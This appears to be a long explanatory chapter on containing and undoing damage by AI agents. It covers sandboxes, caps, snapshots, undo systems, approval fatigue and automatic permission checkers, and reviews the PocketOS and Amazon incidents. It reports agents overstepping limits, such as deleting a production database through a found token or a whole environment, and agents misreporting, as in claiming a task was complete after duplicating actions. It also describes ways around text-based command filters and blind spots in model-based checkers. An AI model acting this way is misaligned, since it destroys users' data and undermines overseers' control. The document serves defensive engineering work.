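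A year later, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues studied a coding agent inside a generic AI company that they reconstructed from public documents (*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, 2026). They did not use FMEA because it suits failures of single components better than interactions. One unsafe action they found with STPA is a stop command that arrives too late because the warning was delayed or the company's decision procedure was slow. They worked with a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, far longer than the nine seconds in which PocketOS lost its database.

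Carlucci and colleagues also used Hollnagel's FRAM, a method for studying how ordinary variations in work combine, and found slower processes. Exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove alerts that never seem to catch a problem, and reviewers have more and more code to check. When the company installs a new model, the agent's behaviour can change overnight while the monitoring stays tuned to the old model. The researchers had already used STPA to name the resulting hazard, safeguards that no longer match the model, but FRAM was better at showing how ordinary work leads to it.

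*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in turning hazards into limits. In its example, an agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease for the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to the user's colleagues. There is no attacker, and the calendar and email tools both work.

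They derive the requirement that emails must leave out private details, then rewrite it as a rule that software can enforce: no data marked private may reach the email tool unless the recipient is entitled to it. A program outside the agent would check each tool call before it runs. The program could block, require or allow a call, or ask the user. In the shop, the same approach would require a completed copy before every deletion.

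Doshi and colleagues tested these rules in a formal model, a mathematical description of the workflow, using a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. The guarantee depends on the labels, so the email can still go out if nobody has marked the appointment as private. The researchers had also not yet built the checking program for real agents.

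### Where the analysis can go wrong

Two competent analysts can draw different control structures for the same workflow and so find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this about their own results. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, found only weak to moderate stability and accuracy in three such methods, including STPA. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way of writing scenarios, partly because beginners get stuck and partly because reviewers need a way to find gaps. The shop could simply ask the employee who prepares the Christmas catalogue to look at the table, because that employee knows something about the photos that no diagram of the storage service contains.

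The effort is considerable but not prohibitive. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that each analysis of a complex Google system takes engineer-weeks. Mylius cites an earlier Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Fixing those defects early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. A first table for one agent with three kinds of request might take an afternoon.

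Language models can do some of the work, and Carlucci and colleagues used one to suggest scenarios. But such tools need checking too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that perform hazard analysis, and finds hazards such as emailing a report with unresolved errors.

For AI agents, the most serious weakness is that the control structure can change after the analyst has drawn it. The storage agent has three kinds of request, so the analyst must fill in 3 × 4 = 12 boxes. With 30 tools there would be 120. Harm can also come from using one tool after another, as in the calendar example, and the number of ordered pairs of tools would rise from 6 to 870. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that researchers often treat a new tool as a neutral addition to an agent's abilities, although it may change how safely the agent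 behaves. Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with one narrow task because they think it is hard to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent.

An agent can also take a route that isn't on the workflow diagram. A diagram of PocketOS's workflow would probably have shown an agent working in staging, with no arrow to the production database. A token in an unrelated file gave the agent access to that database. If the shop's storage agent can't delete a volume directly, it might use a staff password it finds, or cancel the contract that covers the volume.

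The analyst can partly allow for this by drawing an arrow for everything the agent's computer and credentials can reach, whether or not the task needs it. The shop should also repeat the analysis whenever the agent gets a new tool, model or permission. Where possible, it should put the limit in the system that holds the data. A storage service that blocks the deletion of unlabelled volumes will do so however the deletion request reaches it. But an agent with the staff password may be able to change the labels, and cancelling the contract may not involve a deletion request.

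## How can the damage be contained and undone?

Hazard analysis will miss some dangers, so a workflow also needs measures that work on errors nobody foresaw. Containment limits the loss while an error is happening, and recovery restores what was lost. The table shows what several measures would do for the shop whose agent wrongly deletes 50 customer records a minute for 30 minutes.

| Measure | Records lost for good | What defeats it |
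|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | |
| A cap of 100 deletions an hour | 100 | A single request that deletes many records |
| A first batch of 50, which staff check | At most 50 | Staff who don't spot the mistake |
| A 24-hour delay on deletions | None | Nobody noticing within 24 hours |
| Last night's backup, out of the agent's reach | Only customers added since last night | A backup that has been failing unnoticed |

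### Sandboxes and restricted credentials

According to OpenAI, Codex's sandbox by default blocks network access as well as edits outside the current project. The operating system enforces both limits, so a command that would break either one fails, whatever the model was trying to do.

A sandbox does not protect the files inside it, and it can get in the way of real work. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, some of which describe attacks or weaknesses rather than accidents. In 41 reports the sandbox did not suit the work, for example because it blocked a test suite that needed outside files. When a sandbox blocks a command, the software may offer to run it without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers some users turn the sandbox off altogether.

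Many products also filter commands by their text, which is a much weaker protection. If a filter blocks `rm`, an agent can delete the same file with `find -delete` or a line of Python. Zhong and colleagues found this kind of problem in 52 reports. File permissions avoid this problem because they apply to the deletion itself, whichever command the agent uses.

Organisations can restrict credentials by task and by time. For the weekly clean-up, the shop could issue a token that works only on the customer table and expires after an hour. If somebody leaves a copy in a file, as happened at PocketOS, an agent that finds it a month later can't use it. Railway now offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens instead of tokens stored on disk, according to daily.dev's summary of the company's post. But expiry doesn't prevent mistakes while the token is valid. At 50 deletions a minute, the shop's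 agent could delete 3,000 customer records in that hour.

Separating staging from production means giving each its own database, passwords and, ideally, hosting account. A single shared credential defeats the separation, so the shop can try every credential it finds in staging against production and check that each one fails.

### Caps and circuit breakers

With a cap of 100 deletions an hour, the shop's agent would reach its limit in two minutes and then get errors until the hour was over. But if the count resets on the hour and the agent runs from 9:45 to 10:15, it can delete 100 records before ten o'clock and 100 after. Applying the cap to any 60-minute period prevents this. The cap must also count records rather than requests, since one request can empty a table, and it must cover all the shop's agents together. Even a well-designed cap only slows the loss. If nobody notices for 13 hours,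 the agent will have deleted about 1,300 customer records.

A spending cap works in the same way, provided the service checks it before each purchase instead of waiting for a delayed bill.

A circuit breaker stops requests when something appears to be wrong. As with the electrical device it is named after, "closed" means requests flow and "open" means they don't. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* describes a breaker that counts failures while it is closed and opens after a set number within a set period, so occasional errors don't trip it. While it is open, it rejects every request immediately. After a pause, it becomes half-open and lets a few requests through as a trial. One failure opens it again, and a set number of successes in a row closes it.

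A circuit breaker is a good way to stop an agent from sending repeated requests to an overloaded server. It would not have prevented any of the shop's 1,500 wrong deletions, because they all succeeded and an ordinary breaker counts only failures. The shop would need a breaker that stops the agent at signs of a bad result, as its stopping rule about recent customers does.

The pause would also need to change. The default in a Microsoft software library is five seconds, which may be enough for a busy server to recover but won't correct a bad matching rule. The shop's breaker should stay open until an employee has looked at the deletions. When half-open, it should allow only a handful of deletions, which the employee then checks. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* recommends that administrators be able to open or close the circuit manually, which would also give the shop's manager a dependable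 way to stop the deletions.

### Small batches and dry runs

Staged release, which CrowdStrike adopted after its 2024 outage, suits agents as well as software updates. The shop's agent could delete 50 records and wait for an employee to check them, then delete 500, then the rest. In the example every deletion is wrong, so the employee would find the problem in the first batch. A small batch can miss rarer errors. If one deletion in 20 is wrong, a batch of 50 has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one wrong deletion, but if one in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is only 5 per cent. The shop should also try a new model on one branch's list before using it on the others.

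A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. The shop's dry run could list the customers due for deletion, with the date of each one's last purchase. Many dry runs only check that a command would run, and the wrong deletions would have passed that check. The data may also change before the real run, which the shop can deal with by having the real run work from the approved list instead of searching for duplicates again.

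### Recovery objectives at machine speed

Organisations usually set two targets for recovery. The recovery time objective is the longest they are willing to go without a service. The recovery point objective is how much recent data they are willing to lose, measured in time. An organisation with a recovery point objective of one hour must always have a usable copy of its data that is less than an hour old. At PocketOS, the latest usable copy turned out to be three months old.

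The same recovery point allows far more lost work when an agent is making the changes, because agents change so much in a short time. With a target of one hour, a clerk who handles 50 records a day could lose about six changes, which the shop could re-enter by hand. An agent handling 50 records a minute could lose 3,000, or 500 times as many. Many databases can keep a running log of every change, from which staff can rebuild the data as it stood at any chosen minute. This suits agents much better than a nightly copy.

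Recovery is slow because the agent has usually mixed good changes with bad ones. Restoring a copy may take ten minutes, but if staff then have to decide which of 1,500 deletions were right, at 40 an hour, they need another 37.5 hours. Recovery also starts late, because it can't begin until someone notices the error.

### Delays, snapshots and backups

Delayed deletion hides a record immediately but erases it only after a waiting period. With a 24-hour delay, the shop can recover all 1,500 records when the customer phones half an hour after the deletion. But if the agent runs on Friday evening and the shop is closed until Monday, the records will already have been erased. The delay must also cover every way of deleting records, which Railway's did not in April 2026, and the agent must not be able to erase the hidden records itself.

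A snapshot is a copy of a whole system at one moment, and its usefulness depends on how much of the system it includes. In one experiment in *Returning to Development States* (2026), an agent took over a half-finished job that relied on a database. It succeeded in four of five runs when it started from a full snapshot, but in none when it started from the code changes recorded by Git, because Git had not recorded the database. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a similar problem with running programs, which no longer match the files if only the file edits are undone. The shop's website, for example, might still show prices held in memory after staff had restored the price file.

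Some systems automatically take a snapshot before each risky command. The one in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) restores the snapshot if the command reports an error, and otherwise discards it. That handles a failed installation, but a command that deletes the wrong folder normally reports success. The system would then discard the snapshot the user needs to recover the folder.

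Restoring a snapshot can also destroy good work. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had an agent edit a file, then made a legitimate change to another paragraph. Restoring the original file removed the agent's edit but also erased the legitimate change, in all four versions of the test. A method that compared and merged the versions of the file kept the legitimate change, but when both edits were on the same line, it stopped and left the decision to a person. In the shop, going back to nine o'clock would lose every order placed since. Restoring only the records the agent deleted would be better. The database log can identify those records if the agent has its own credential, but not if the agent shares the staff password.

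A backup is no protection if the agent's credentials can delete it, as PocketOS found. A Git history on a programmer's own computer has the same weakness, because it sits in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete along with everything else. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the damage was recoverable, 40 per cent involved permanent loss. The shop also has to keep its backups long enough. If it keeps seven nightly copies and nobody notices the deletions for eight days, the deleted customer records will be missing from every copy.

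Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that combines several of these ideas. The agent works on what looks like the user's disk, but the real files stay unchanged until the user accepts the changes, and the agent can't accept them itself. After each command the agent sees a list of the files that changed, and it can go back to an earlier snapshot. The researchers tested YoloFS with Anthropic's Claude Code on 11 routine commands that secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight cases. In the other three it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, and only the user's final review could have caught it. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the damage would be harder to spot in a real project. YoloFS also protects only local files, so it could not have stopped a request to Railway.

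### Requests that are safe to repeat

An agent that receives no confirmation may repeat a request that has already succeeded. When the shop's agent asks a voucher service to send a customer a $20 voucher and gets no reply, the customer may receive two vouchers if the agent tries again and none if it doesn't.

The standard remedy for duplicate requests is an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. The service carries out only the first request with a given key. If the key arrives again, the service returns the original result and does not, for example, send a second voucher.

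*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in 25,930 runs, using simulated services that failed in 12 different ways. When an action had gone through but the reply was missing, the strongest models checked whether it had happened before trying again, and they duplicated it in 0.5 per cent of runs. When the original request was slow, the same models duplicated the action in 56 per cent of runs, because the check found nothing, they tried again, and the original request then arrived too.

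Li proves that no amount of checking before a retry can rule out a duplicate unless there is a known limit on how late a request can arrive. The agent cannot tell a lost request from a slow one until the slow one arrives, so any rule that makes it retry after a lost request will also make it retry after a sufficiently slow one. When every service accepted keys that identify a retry as the same request, the share of test runs with duplicates fell from 28 to 4 per cent. In the remaining cases, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it on the second. Ordinary software could prevent both errors by attaching the keys itself.

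The agents' own reports were little use for finding the duplicates, because in 90 per cent of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### Undoing a whole task

An agent's task usually involves many actions, and some may succeed before one fails. The software can then return to a checkpoint, which is a saved state, or run compensating actions, which reverse the effects of earlier actions. For example, cancelling a hotel room reverses booking it. Database researchers described the use of compensating actions in 1987 under the name "saga". A saga splits a long job into steps and gives each step a compensating action. If one step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

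Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) were among the first to apply these ideas to language models, in *GoEX*. They argued that people can often judge the result of an action more easily than the proposal, so software should let agents act and let people undo what they did. For databases, GoEX can leave a change provisional until the user confirms it, which is reliable but may hold up other users. It can also ask the model to write a command that reverses the change and test it on a small copy of the database, which is faster but relies on the model. For actions that can't be undone, GoEX limits the agent to the credentials for the service named in the user's request. The paper describes a design and reports no measurements.

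Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, did measure the value of undo. STRATUS is a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud systems. It records the state of the system, runs at most 20 commands, and compares the severity of the fault before and after:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × failed machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each problem counts towards severity. If severity has risen or the system has crashed, a separate undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last. STRATUS blocks commands that it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can, for example by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

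STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems when it could undo its failed attempts before trying again. It solved three when it could retry without undoing them, and two when it had only one attempt. Retrying therefore helped little unless the agents could undo their mistakes first. The sample is small and the model, GPT-4o, is old, but the difference is large. The results on a second set of 18 problems are less convincing. STRATUS again solved nine, but in eight problems it took advantage of faults that disappeared when it restarted the affected program, and many real faults would not.

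This kind of undo would also miss damage that the severity formula doesn't measure. If the shop's agent deleted 1,500 customers, there would be no alerts, broken guarantees or failed machines, so STRATUS would measure no increase in severity and keep the change.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) runs compensating actions from a log, so undoing an action doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns both the agent's context and its working environment to a checkpoint. It also gives the agent a note about what went wrong, since a restored agent may well make the same mistake again without one.

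In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. They concluded that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after the restore. The exact numbers are uncertain because they rest on one model's judgements.

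They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question in a simulated company's chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then waited for 81 turns. Resetting the agent would have ended the waiting but left the account with the wrong name. A restored agent can even repeat a payment if its memory is reset to a point before the payment but the bank's records are not.

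### What cannot be undone

Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for restoring something exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is undoing the action must be able to put that state back without anyone else's help. No outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. If the shop's mailing program has already told 1,500 customers that their accounts are closed, restoring the accounts doesn't meet the third condition.

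A refund compensates for a mistaken payment but doesn't erase it. A customer whom the shop charged twice may have gone overdrawn before the money comes back. If an agent publishes a password, the shop can change it, but it can't change a customer's published home address. Physical effects are often just as final. Once a courier has collected 500 coats sold at 80 cents each, the shop can only ask for them back.

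Many of the tools that agents use can take actions that can't be undone. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools by how far their effects could be reversed. Of the 203 that change anything, they labelled 115 irreversible. These labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the originals. Most of the new ratings that differed were stricter, so the draft probably doesn't exaggerate the problem.

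The best protection against harm from an irreversible action is to delay it. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Their system, Atomix, makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them (perhaps for a fee), but holds the email until every booking has succeeded. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the hotel and the car and doesn't send the email. In a test with 1,000 emails, it held back all 500 that should not have been sent and sent the other 500.

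The researchers also gave each tool call in 30 customer-service tasks a 30 per cent chance of failing. Atomix finished 57 per cent of the tasks cleanly, while most alternatives finished between 0 and 7 per cent. Returning to a checkpoint and replaying the steps did about as well, at 53 per cent. This simpler method may be enough for this purpose, although it can't recall an email that has already been sent.

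Atomix relies on someone classifying each tool correctly. If the shop listed "send email" as reversible, Atomix would send the message immediately. Holding an action also doesn't work when the next step needs its result. For example, an agent that needs a customer's reply to continue can't hold its question until the task is done.

### What the protections cost

Most of these measures slow work down. With a cap of 100 deletions an hour, clearing 2,000 real duplicates takes 20 hours instead of 40 minutes. With undo and retries, STRATUS took about 13½ minutes per problem, compared with just over a minute for a single attempt, and cost about five times as much. The cost is still low compared with that of an engineer's time, but 13½ minutes is a long wait during an outage.

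People switch off protections that slow them down. One Cursor user in the study by Zhong and colleagues turned off delete protection so the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. A protection that interrupts less often is more likely to stay on. In 112 routine tasks, Claude Code interrupted the user an average of 0.9 times per task without YoloFS and 0.4 times with it, and completed about as many tasks either way.

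Automatic recovery can also cause damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent recorded a change in Git and a colleague then recorded another. The usual command for undoing the latest change removed the colleague's change from the history and kept the agent's. A simple check for later changes would have prevented this. In Li's tests, automatically repeating failed requests lowered the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once, from 72 to 50 per cent.

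Companies already use agents to diagnose and repair faults in their live systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, includes one such system whose operator reported 7.1 per cent "agent-induced errors" after more than a year. According to the review, every report from live use comes from the company that built the agent, so the true figures could be worse. A repair agent therefore needs its own limits on what it can do, and credentials that don't give it access to the backups.

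### Recovery drills and working without the agent

In a recovery drill, staff restore a system to find out whether they can. Wu's backup failed for 60 days before anyone noticed, and one attempt to restore from it would have revealed the problem. The shop could copy its workflow into staging with invented customer records, let the agent delete 1,500 of them, and ask an employee who didn't build the system to restore them. The employee should time the work and check that orders placed after the deletions survive. A drill can also reveal obstacles that nobody planned for, such as a recovery password stored on the system that is down, which is roughly what happened to Google in 2012.

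Drills carry a small risk of their own, as with Knight Capital's leftover test data in 2011. The shop should therefore end each drill by deleting the invented customers and cancelling any temporary credentials.

The agent should be off while staff repair the damage, so the shop needs a way to carry on without it. The website might keep taking orders while the customer list stays closed to changes and duplicates pile up, which would do little harm for a week or two. If the agent also sets prices or answers customers, the shop has to decide in advance which of those jobs can wait and who will do the others by hand.

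Those employees need the passwords, written instructions and recent practice, perhaps an hour a month. The practice also makes it easier to stop the agent early. A manager who thinks the shop can't trade without the agent may let it run while looking into a customer's complaint. At 50 records a minute, a ten-minute delay affects another 500 customers.

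## Can human approval prevent these failures, and what does "user error" explain?

Most agent software can pause before a risky action and ask a person to approve it. Whether that person catches an error nobody foresaw, such as a bad deletion, depends on how often the software asks, what it shows, and how well the person still knows the work.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly has to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong.

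Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator who has spent years watching may have lost those skills by the time the plant behaves strangely, when running it takes better-than-average skill. The operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to act at once has no time to do this.

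Human monitoring is also unreliable because even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Some plants made operators write down the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. They can presumably also click "approve" without noticing what they are approving.

Bainbridge's more serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it makes decisions better than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions. The person can't follow the decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The clothing shop's manager can't compare 50 pairs of customers a minute, but can notice that the customer list has shrunk by a tenth. For failures that take only seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If nobody could provide one and the consequences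 of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

Approving an agent's action is easier in one respect than taking manual control of an automated plant, because the agent waits for an answer. But the reviewer's knowledge can fade just as an operator's does. An employee who used to merge the shop's duplicate records by hand may know that the two Harrises at one address are mother and daughter, while a successor who has only approved the agent's requests would not. Bainbridge reported a similar worry in 1983, that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

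### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that sends a reviewer about five approval requests a day with one that sends about 500. By the 300th harmless request, the reviewer is likely to approve whatever comes next. Requiring approval more often can therefore let more harmful actions through.

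Users of Claude Code accepted 93 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August the figure was 97 per cent. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because if one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 per cent.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little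 to lose, so developers may be more careful with their own databases. Anthropic also reported these results while explaining why it wanted to replace the prompts.

People did much better in a smaller experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background. Each supervised an agent through 18 simulated everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on automatic review, and the third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

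The standing rules blocked the smallest share of unwanted actions, 20 percentage points less than individual approval. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under standing rules, a person had approved 133.

Yan's figures imply that individual approval blocked roughly 60 per cent of the unwanted actions, compared with 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's participants may have blocked more because they answered at most 18 prompts, which described everyday actions instead of computer commands, and because more than a third of the actions were unwanted. In real work, harmful requests are much rarer, and people are worse at spotting rare things.

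Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make developers much more careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. (This is not the Wu who studied silent failures in his own assistant.) Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often, perhaps because they used agents more heavily. The sample was not representative, and developers may have overstated how careful they are.

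Many users eventually turn off the prompts altogether. Of the 290 reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 80 involved actions that users had let the software approve automatically. Prompts with too little information contributed to 31 reports. For example, a prompt might show only `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

### A model as the reviewer

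Anthropic responded by giving most approvals to a second language model. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Other actions, including most commands, go to the second model, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reviews the action again, this time writing out its reasoning. If it confirms the block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user.

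The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic left out the explanations because a persuasive one could lead the checker to allow a dangerous action, and the results because an attacker may have hidden instructions in them. These omissions make honest mistakes harder to detect. For example, if the agent tries to delete job "abc123", the checker can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

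The checker wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17 per cent (about nine) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history.

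An outside test also found that consent was the weak point. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), Claude Code's checker missed 67 per cent of 24 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. When the checker was given an explicit statement of that authorisation, it missed 8 per cent. The same change reduced the miss rate of the checker in OpenAI's Codex from 92 per cent to between 20 and 26 per cent. Adding information about the action's target did not reduce misses overall. A user can therefore help an automatic checker by stating what the task includes, such as "delete only volumes labelled disposable".

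Auto mode also did far better than people in Anthropic's own experiment, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, which suggests that having a tired person check commands after auto mode would achieve little. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

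### Four harmful actions in 20,000 requests

Suppose the shop's agents make 20,000 requests in a year, or 80 each working day, and one in 1,000 is harmful. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the 20 harmful requests stops 16 and lets four through. The shop can tolerate this if all four set wrong coat prices, but 80 per cent is far too low if one of them deletes the customer list.

At ten seconds a request, the reviewer also spends 56 hours a year reviewing requests, almost all of it approving harmless actions. The table shows how other arrangements would change the result. The tired reviewer's catch rate comes from Anthropic's testers, and the checker's error rates come from its March tests. The 80 and 40 per cent figures are invented.

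| Arrangement | What a person reads | Harmful actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Alert reviewer, who catches 80% | 20,000 requests | 4 |
| Tired reviewer, who catches 13.6% | 20,000 requests | 17 |
| Batches of 50, where the reviewer catches 40% | 400 lists | 12 |
| Automatic checker alone | Nothing | 3 or 4 |
| Checker flags requests, and an alert reviewer decides | About 97 requests | 7 |

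The checker alone would also block about 80 harmless actions. If a reviewer decided on everything it flags, those 80 would go ahead, but the reviewer would approve some of the harmful actions that the checker correctly stopped. The shop could reduce this harm by letting the reviewer overrule the checker only for actions that staff can undo.

Approving requests in batches saves time, but each request gets less attention, and a harmful one is easy to miss among 49 harmless ones. Batching works better when every request follows from one decision. If the manager approves the rule that two customers with the same surname and postcode are one person, one approval covers all 1,500 deletions, and the manager has time to notice that the rule would also match married couples. People seem to look harder at plans. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them, though no doubt often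 because they prefer a different approach, not because the plan is dangerous. Approving a plan protects the shop only if the software stops the agent from departing from it.

### Cost Explorer, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, stopped working in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused the interruption, and Amazon published a rebuttal.

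The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times report, in which four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption. Engineers had let Kiro make some changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that was normally required. One senior employee called this outage and another involving a different AI tool "small but entirely foreseeable".

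Amazon called the interruption brief and extremely limited, and said no customer had contacted it about it. It blamed "user error" in the form of a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). The engineer had broader permissions than expected, and Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It denied that a second event had affected AWS. Its new safeguards included mandatory peer review for access to production.

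These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, because an agent can choose to delete an environment and a misconfigured role can allow it to. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything.

Amazon says that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before any action, so somebody had either turned the prompts off or approved the deletion. It is unclear which, though the senior employee's remark that engineers let the agent work "without intervention" suggests the prompts were off.

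### Amazon's website, March 2026

Three months later, Amazon's retail website had several outages in a week. Internal documents reportedly recorded 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders on 2 March, when customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. An outage on 5 March reportedly led to another 6.3 million lost orders. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives these figures, which Amazon's public correction does not mention.

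Ars Technica (2026), in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, reports that a briefing note for an internal meeting listed new uses of generative AI whose safeguards were not fully established among the contributing factors. The reference to AI was removed before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions of the note (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*).

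Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI", and that its systems had let a user error have a broader effect than it should have.

NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of the internal documents, links Amazon's AI tool Q to the outage on 2 March. It attributes the larger outage to a change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. If that is right, about 98 per cent of the reported lost orders came from a change that skipped the existing review, and AI may not have been involved.

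For 90 days, Amazon reportedly required two people to review each change to about 335 critical systems, along with more documentation and automatic checks. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction". Early reports also said that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) records that Amazon denied this. The denial is compatible with the 90-day rules, which applied to all changes to those systems, whether or not an engineer used AI.

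The wiki incident shows that human approval may not prevent harm. The AI tool's advice affected the website only because an engineer decided to follow it, and the engineer may have had no easy way to tell that the advice was based on an outdated wiki page.

### What "user error" explains

Amazon has a good case for its explanation of the December interruption. If a role permits deleting a production environment, a typing mistake, a faulty script or an agent can delete it. Fixing the role protects against all three, whereas replacing Kiro with another tool would leave the permission in place. Railway could make the same point about PocketOS, because the token would also have let a person's script delete the volume.

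But the argument also rules out the engineer as the cause. If the same role would have failed with any tool, it could also have failed with any engineer, which leaves the role and the missing second approval as the cause. Amazon's remedies fit this explanation better than "user error", because peer review changes the system every engineer works in.

The argument also doesn't rule out that the tool contributed. A permission makes a deletion possible, but how often deletions happen depends on who or what uses the permission. Amazon said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Even if each change an agent makes is no more likely to be a mistake than an engineer's, an agent that makes many more changes will cause more accidents.

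Woods and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker both argue that an investigation should start with "human error" and then look beyond the user. The action usually seemed reasonable at the time, and people call it an error only with the hindsight that Cook warned about. On this view, an investigator of the wiki incident would ask why the page was still there, whether the tool showed the page's age, and why one engineer's mistake could affect so much of the website. Amazon partly answered the last question when it blamed its systems for the size of the effect.

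Critics can object that this reasoning never ends and leaves nobody responsible, because people also wrote the wiki and configured the role, and an investigator can always find an earlier decision. In practice, the investigator can stop after finding a change that would protect the next person in the same position. Requiring the tool to show the date of its source might do that, but concluding that the engineer should have been more careful would not.

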